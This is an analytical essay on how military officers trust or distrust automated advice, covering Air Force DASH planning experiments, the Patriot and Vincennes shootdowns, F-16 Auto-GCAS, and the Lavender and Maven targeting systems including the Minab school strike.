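General Claude said that not all of the DASH 2 tools' plans were completely viable. In one example he gave, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for clouds that would interfere with it. Such a plan pairs a real weapon with a real target but overlooks the clouds, so despite the article's headline, it isn't a hallucination in the usual sense of a language model making something up. The published accounts of DASH 2 give more evidence of unusable plans than of invented information.

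An omission like this may matter more to a study of trust than an obvious invention. Any battle manager would reject a plan that used a nonexistent aircraft, but to notice the infrared problem, she must know how the sensor works, remember the weather and think to connect the two. Breaking Defense similarly says that subtle errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct.

The volume of plans makes checking harder still. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would need 50 hours to review what the software produced in one hour. In practice she would look at only a few, and the tools ranked their recommendations to help her choose. The share of valid plans therefore matters less than whether the top-ranked plans are valid and whether she would notice if they weren't.

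General Claude blamed the errors partly on how little time programmers had to build in checks, and he expected later tools to do better. The 97% score in DASH 3 seems to support him, but it is weak evidence that the programmers had solved the problem of the infrared weapon and the clouds, because the simulation could not fully include weather. Organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed, and Colonel Ohlund said that weather was not a main focus of the exercise.

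He also said that his team saw no hallucinations in DASH 3. That is encouraging, but hallucinations are only one kind of error, and 3% of even the best tool's plans were invalid.

### What the scores leave out

The comparison between 97% and 48% favours the machines, partly because the first figure is for the best tool, while the second appears to cover human plans in general. If seven tools each produced valid plans 80% of the time, and evaluators scored 30 plans from each, the best of the seven would score about 90% by luck alone. Scoring many more plans would reduce the effect of luck, but the best tool's score would still be a poor guide to how well the tool an officer eventually receives will perform.

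The humans also faced unusually difficult conditions, as Colonel Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of new material, and the organisers deliberately put the humans under stress. The company behind the best tool, by contrast, had converted all the briefing material into a form its software could use. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

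The head of the Air Force programme disclosed these caveats. But most of the figures came from official articles, and the Air Force both ran the exercises and wants to develop the technology. An outside team with access to every tool's results and to the criteria for a "viable" plan could show how typical the best result was.

Measuring trust requires data on crews' decisions, which even perfectly fair scores of a tool's performance would not provide. Suppose a tool produces 100 plans, of which 70 are sound and 30 are flawed. One crew approves all of them, and another approves 65 of the sound plans and 5 of the flawed ones. The tool's speed and 70% success rate are the same in both cases, but 30% of the plans the first crew approves are flawed, compared with about 7% for the second.

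As with strike approvals, researchers would need separate acceptance rates for sound and flawed plans, not just the overall share of plans that officers accept.

The Air Force's evidence about trust consists mainly of participants' remarks. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen told Henley that she was sceptical at first, but that some of the AI's answers were "about 80% solutions", which increased her trust. She treated them as a starting point and did not expect them to be perfect. That sounds like a sensible way to use the software, and it suggests that she does not resist machine advice on principle. She also praised the tools for being easy to use and saving time, but neither makes a plan more likely to work.

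One lieutenant quoted in an official article can't represent everyone who took part. In a contrasting anecdote from The War Zone, a pilot in an earlier test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, turned off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. Nobody can say whether he was averse to algorithms or right to be worried without knowing what the assistant would have done.

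In the first exercise, some participants also worked directly with programmers and suggested changes to the software as it developed. This may have improved their judgement by teaching them where the software was weak, but it may also have made them fonder of a product they had helped to build. Neither effect would apply to officers who receive finished software from a supplier.

The Air Force has continued the exercises in 2026. In one, a Space Force officer led a joint crew. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* quotes an official who said that a well-designed tool can free up an operator's attention. The operator might use that attention to check the tool's advice, or might turn to other tasks and check it less. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions and better human-machine teamwork in a related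 experiment. Neither the official's comment nor the reported improvements show how often crews catch a bad recommendation.

### A wargame that would measure deference

DASH already has much of what such a test would need. Its crews work under time pressure, and the Air Force compares them with crews who have no AI. The most important addition would be to plant errors in sound plans. Each error, such as the infrared weapon on a cloudy day, would be one that a competent officer could find with the information she has. Researchers would then know that these plans were wrong, even though there may be no single best course of action in a battle.

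Experienced officers with plenty of time would first have to review the plans to confirm that the flaws were detectable. If these officers also missed a flaw, a crew that approved the plan in the exercise would be showing a lack of information or skill, not too much trust. Flaws should also be fairly rare. The advice in the West Point aircraft task was wrong half the time, which would soon teach a crew to ignore it. If one plan in ten were flawed, crews would still have a reason to use the software.

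Experiments need a comparison group of crews without AI because people make the same mistakes on their own. Suppose unaided crews choose an unsuitable infrared weapon 15% of the time, and crews whose software recommends it choose it 40% of the time on the same problems. The bad advice would then account for about 25 of those 40 percentage points. A third group could get the same recommendations but be told they came from a human staff officer. If those crews also chose the weapon 40% of the time, the problem would be deference to advice in general rather than automation bias.

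Researchers should randomly vary the time limit for crews with and without AI. For example, crews with ten minutes might approve 90% of sound plans and 40% of flawed ones, while crews with two minutes might approve 92% and 75%. If one plan in ten were flawed, the overall approval rate would rise only from 85% to about 90%. But the gap between approval rates for sound and flawed plans would shrink from 50 points to 17, which would mean that crews with less time were much worse at telling them apart.

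Officers should be able to amend plans as well as accept or reject them, since Lieutenant Nguyen and her colleagues used the software's output as a draft. Researchers would then need to record whether an amendment removed the flaw, because a crew that changed the take-off time but left the infrared weapon in place would have missed it despite seeming to have examined the plan carefully. The software should also sometimes fail to mention a threat that is visible elsewhere on the screen, to test for errors of omission.

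The exercises may offer an easier first step because their tools differed in quality. If crews approved a larger share of plans from the reliable tools than from the unreliable ones, that would suggest calibrated trust. Crews would have to rotate between tools without knowing the tools' scores, so that a more careful crew didn't always work with the same one. The Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance, workload and teamwork during DASH 2. If its records show which plans crews chose, the wing might be able to calculate how often crews approved plans that evaluators later judged invalid.

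A full test would require many more crews than a typical exercise. Suppose each crew reviews 20 plans, two of them flawed, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the approval of flawed plans from 30% to 50%. They would need about 90 decisions on flawed plans in each condition, which means 45 crews, or somewhat more because decisions by the same crew tend to be similar. Each condition would therefore need nearly as many teams as the Stanford game had in total. Testing officers individually would require fewer people, but no colleague could then catch an officer's mistake.

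## Accidents and combat use of automated advice

Automated air defences provide older evidence than any wargame, and it comes from crews who acted on machine readings in combat. In 2003 US Army crews shot down two friendly aircraft after their Patriot missile system misidentified them. In 1988 the Navy cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner although its Aegis combat system held correct data about the flight. The first accident seems to show too much trust in the machine and the second too little, but the official inquiries only partly support this contrast, since the *Vincennes* crew misused one machine reading and overlooked another.

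### The Patriot shootings

Patriot's main job in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending and destroyed at least eight. But batteries also fired on a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified one aircraft as a radar-homing missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the share of engagements that hit friendly forces at 18%, which matches two out of eleven.

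Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in those 30 days, so even a very low error rate could have produced a dangerous number of false alarms. If Patriot had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and a "missile" label would have been right 69% of the time. If it had mistaken one in 1,000, the label would have been right only 18% of the time.

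Patriot crews were badly prepared for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board describes a largely automatic procedure and operators who were "trained to trust the system's software", which would have suited a heavy missile attack. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened.

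Operators followed wrong advice, but they may have had little information with which to correct it, so their actions alone don't prove automation bias. The radio system that lets aircraft identify themselves as friendly worked very poorly. Links to other air defence units were also weak, so a battery could be, in the board's words, "very much alone". The board often lacked the data to establish exactly what went wrong.

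*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how armed forces buy and develop software, and uses this to explain both the Patriot and *Vincennes* accidents. It also describes an earlier Patriot problem that more sceptical operators would not have solved, in which the computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists had already written a fix but didn't treat it as urgent, because they doubted that crews would run the computer that long without restarting it.

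### What the *Vincennes* crew believed

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the ship's Aegis system identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, while the crew reported it as military and descending.

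Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. The Aegis data showed a transponder code of the kind civilian aircraft use, which military aircraft can also send, and an altitude that rose throughout the flight.

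The crew began to believe they faced an Iranian F-14 fighter after misreading a signal. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the zone where his equipment picked up replies stayed over the airfield while the airliner flew on. The equipment displayed a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and he attributed it to the airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the officer coordinating air defence had a sailor look for the flight in the published schedule. The sailor missed it, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the two airports were in different time zones.

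The altitude error is harder to explain. A petty officer kept reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed these reports on without checking the display in front of him. The airliner was at about 12,950 feet and still climbing when the ship fired its first missile, but several of the crew later remembered an altitude near 7,800 feet. Navy medical officers suggested that under stress the petty officer had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected.

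The adviser testified that he had "reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. He relied on his colleagues' reports and never compared them with the screen. The displays made this easier, since the large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched could not show altitude in real time. The incident is not a clear case of algorithm aversion, because the published findings don't describe anyone who read the correct altitude and decided that the computer was wrong.

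The inquiry's senior officers also disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been decisive. Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft at the true altitude could still have attacked, and the captain had many other reasons for suspicion. The captain had known of the possible threat for less than four minutes.

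A nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, tracked the same aircraft. Her captain judged it no threat, partly because of its course relative to his ship and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. But the aircraft was not heading straight for him, so his better judgement doesn't show that his crew used machines more wisely.

### How procedure decides reliance in advance

Kahn and colleagues compare the two accidents because Patriot and Aegis have very similar automatic functions. Each system can leave identification to people or do it automatically, and can either pick out threats for a person to engage or fire by itself unless a person stops it. The Army and Navy used these functions differently.

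| | Army Patriot | Navy Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual approach | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified sailors help to identify a track, even when the system is in an automatic mode |
| Training | Rote drills, according to critics | Manual warned that the equipment which identifies friendly aircraft might malfunction |
| Accident | Crews fired on friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified | Crew reported a descending fighter while the system's data showed a climbing aircraft |

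A default setting can change how much a crew relies on a machine even if nobody's trust changes. Suppose Patriot mislabels 100 friendly aircraft as missiles. The operator has time to examine 40 of them, and she recognises 30 as friendly. If the system fires unless she stops it, it will fire at the other 70. If it fires only with her approval, and she approves only what she has examined, it will fire at 10. But if 100 real missiles arrive, requiring her approval lets at least 60 through because she has no time to examine them. This is why the Army's preference for speed made sense against the attack it expected.

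Training can remove the protection gained by requiring a person to confirm each engagement. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. Drills that reward quick confirmation can turn approval into a reflex, and an operator who has practised this for years may not feel that they are choosing whether to trust the machine.

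The comparison between the services is suggestive, but it is based on very few accidents, and the crews faced different threats with different information. The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* accident. Its warnings about faulty equipment may be lessons from that accident, so they can't show how the crew was thinking in 1988.

Distrusting equipment doesn't necessarily make a crew slower to fire, either. Under the same manual, sailors had to assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and it gave no correct friendly reply. A sailor who doubted the machine could still shoot down an airliner by following that rule.

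After the Patriot shootings, the Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, along with changes to software, displays and training. It also called for better identification equipment and links between units. Without that equipment and those links, more control would help operators little, because they would still have no good way to tell which of the system's labels were wrong.

### F-16 pilots and a system that takes the controls

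Most of what is known about reliance on automation in the armed forces comes from individual tests or disasters, but researchers followed pilots' trust in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) after it entered service. The system takes control of an F-16 when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, perhaps because the pilot has lost consciousness or doesn't know where the ground is.

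Pilots fiercely resisted the system at first, according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation whose slides the Air Force cleared for release in 2017. By then the system had four confirmed "saves". The presentation attributes pilots' growing trust to interviews and surveys of pilots, publicity, repeated revisions and a design that pilots could understand. *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, describes the first save, of an F-16 over Syria, and the start of a large survey as part of the field research.

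Lyons, Ho and colleagues first studied the test pilots who had flown with the automatic ground collision avoidance system during its development. These pilots' trust depended on evidence that the system was reliable and on a design that avoided nuisance activations, in which it takes control when the pilot is in no danger. *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) then examined operational fighter pilots, whose views matter more for everyday use because they didn't help to develop the system.

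Nhut Ho and other researchers reported the first year of a longer field study in 2017. They interviewed F-16 pilots and found that most accepted and trusted the system, though with a healthy scepticism. News of pilots it had saved strengthened their trust. The researchers also found that a display cue that shows when the system is close to taking over might change how pilots fly. A pilot who uses the cue to judge how low he can safely go is relying on the system for advice, although it is meant as a last resort.

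These pilots came to trust a machine that overrides humans after it had shown what it could do, so they did not object to such machines on principle. But this is a favourable case for automation, since the system does what the pilot wants and kills no one when it works. Someone could welcome software that keeps her from hitting a mountain and still object to software that chooses whom to kill.

Auto-GCAS also requires no decision from the pilot at the critical moment. The pilot relies on it by leaving it switched on, whereas an officer using a targeting system has to judge each recommendation.

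Pilots also get clearer feedback than officers who approve air strikes. A pilot who regains consciousness at 3,000 feet in a climbing aircraft knows that the system was right to intervene, and can also tell when it takes control needlessly. An officer who approves an air strike may never learn who was in the building, so her trust could rise with every strike because nobody reports a mistake. The F-16 studies therefore suggest that trust can follow performance when users can see how well the system performs, which they often can't in targeting.

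### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported for the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* on an AI system called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants during the war in Gaza. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the person was a man.

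The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to check independently that each target met the legal definition. These accounts differ about what the software did, but they conflict less about the checks than they seem to, because an officer under pressure can finish a required independent check in 20 seconds.

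The officers also said that their superiors had authorised wide use of Lavender's lists after a manual check of a sample suggested that the system was right about 90% of the time. From then on, the officers were in effect required to treat its identifications as orders. If this is true, the 20-second checks are poor evidence of personal automation bias. Their superiors had already decided how far to trust the software, so officers would have approved much the same targets whether or not they trusted it themselves.

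If the 90% accuracy figure had held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of the identifications would have been wrong. Checking that a target is male can reveal that the software flagged a woman by mistake, but not that it flagged a policeman or a militant's relative with the same name.

The error rate also depended on the minimum score commanders required. Lavender gave people a score, and the officers said that the number of targets changed with this threshold. A lower threshold adds people against whom the evidence is weaker. For example, if the first 10,000 names were 95% correct and a lower threshold added 10,000 that were 75% correct, the share of wrong names would rise from 5% to 15%. An officer who saw only a name and a recommendation couldn't tell which group the name came from. One of Abraham's sources said that on days with too few targets, commanders pressed for more and accepted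 a lower threshold.

All of this depends on anonymous officers, who may have spoken because they were troubled by what they saw. Their accounts can't establish how long a typical check took across the Israeli military. It is also unknown how long the same officers spent checking targets that human analysts proposed, and without that information their accounts can't be compared with the aversion to AI reported in *Black Box Warfare*.

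### Maven before the Iran war

The Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one screen and suggests targets and weapons. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested it in exercises for several years. Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported in 2024 that a targeting officer there could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven (45 seconds each) and 30 without it (two minutes each).

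The officer's speed is worrying partly because the system seems to be less accurate than human analysts. Manson reported that the corps's analysts could identify a tank correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) also gives a figure of roughly 60% for identifying objects. If the choice were between "tank" and "not a tank", and the errors were independent, Maven would be right in only 22% of its disagreements with an analyst, so the analyst should nearly always keep his own answer.

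These figures measure object recognition in images, and they may be out of date. Maven also does much that doesn't depend on recognising objects, such as combining reports and passing a target to the unit that will strike it. An officer can sensibly trust it with those tasks but not with recognition. Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, made a similar distinction when he told Military Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

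There is little sign that the early use of AI made strikes safer. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined the introduction of AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased. AI may not have caused the increase, since the number of strikes or the rules for approving them could have changed in the same period. But the finding is evidence against assuming that giving officers more information will protect civilians.

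### The school in Minab

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One was a primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths there and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times. No one corrected the database entry after later reviews of the building. It is unclear whether Central Command did an optional check of the intelligence's accuracy before the strike.

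In the first weeks, former officials blamed people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that the compound had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over decades. His sources thought that people had reviewed the targets in the day or two before the strike. The reviewers could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but only if they were already suspicious.

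A Pentagon inquiry apparently attributed a larger role to AI. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises Bloomberg's report on the findings, which drew on officials who knew of them. Some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Officials also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets.

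The two accounts are compatible. People left a wrong entry in the database, and others may have assumed that software would catch it. If so, the second group made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing was wrong. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it isn't responsible for identifying deficiencies in intelligence and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Staff may have trusted the system to make a check it was never designed to make.

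Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). That would add an error of commission. However, The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) stresses that nothing so far shows that AI decided on the attack by itself. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, so outsiders could not check who saw which warning or how long anyone spent on the target.

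The strike might also have happened without AI. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after American target databases did not contain its new location. To show that Maven made the Minab error more likely, investigators would need evidence that planners would have checked the site more carefully without it, for example because they would have had fewer targets to review.

After the strike, Palantir built tools to review intelligence again and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. These tools could prevent a similar disaster, but they could also give officers a better reason to skip their own checks, which would make any outdated entry the tools missed more likely to go unnoticed.

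### Why officers might defer in combat and not in a survey

In experiments, an officer judges one case at a time and can say no without penalty. In a war, headquarters may want a certain number of targets by a certain time. Suppose an officer has 100 proposed targets and must send forward 80. She approves 80 whether or not she trusts the software, so her approval rate reflects the quota. Any distrust would be visible only in which 20 targets she rejected.

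Time has a similar effect. In an interview replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claimed that 50 to 100 people took six months to plan about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war. In the Iran war, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 52 to 104 hours of work per target in 2003 and about two and a half minutes in 2026.

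This is a supplier's estimate and may leave out reviewers later in the process. Still, two and a half minutes is too short to examine a building's history. An officer with so little time can either accept the software's work or send back most of the list, which would mean defying the plan.

Orders can override an officer's opinion of the software. The Israeli officers said they had instructions to accept Lavender's identifications, and the American planners had to prepare an overwhelming assault. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, said that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If commanders judge targeting staff by how many targets they produce, the staff will have reason to keep approving targets whether or not they trust the software.

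Responsibility is also easier to share in a headquarters than in an experiment. An analyst, a lawyer and a commander may each review a target and assume that the others have checked it. If three reviewers each independently caught half of all mistakes, about 12% would get past all three. If each relaxed because of the other two and caught only a fifth, 51% would get through. The *Vincennes* crew had a similar problem without any AI. Four people believed that the airliner was descending, and investigators couldn't tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

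These pressures could explain why the same officers might be averse to AI in an experiment but approve nearly everything it suggests in a war. This explanation is largely untested. No study has measured the same people in both settings, and the Israeli and American reports don't include the approval rates that would show how much officers deferred.

### The decisions that nobody investigates

Accidents also give a distorted picture of how often officers misjudge machines. Investigators spent weeks on the seven minutes before the *Vincennes* fired, but there is no inquiry when a crew correctly accepts an identification or overrides a wrong one and lets an airliner pass. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times in 2003. Two of those observations ended in shootings, but it isn't known how often operators rejected a false label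 in the others.

Without those cases, even a long list of accidents can mislead. Suppose crews without automation would wrongly shoot down two aircraft in every 100,000 encounters, and crews with it would shoot down one. If every crew has the automation, every accident will involve it, and investigators may find signs of misplaced trust each time, even though the automation has halved the number of accidents.

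Cases in which officers wrongly reject automated advice are even harder to find. There will be an inquiry if an officer rejects a sound warning and a missile hits her ship, but if she rejects a sound target recommendation and the enemy commander escapes, nobody may ever learn that the software was right. Combat reports will therefore tend to include more cases of automation bias than of algorithm aversion, even if officers are equally prone to both.

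Accident inquiries and press reports have not been able to show how often officers approve sound and unsound advice under real pressure. Armed forces could partly fill this gap with records they may already keep. A targeting system can log each recommendation, how long the officer looked at it and what the officer decided. Reviewers who don't know the decisions could then judge a random sample of recommendations, including rejected ones, on the evidence available at the time. This would give separate approval rates for sound and unsound advice.
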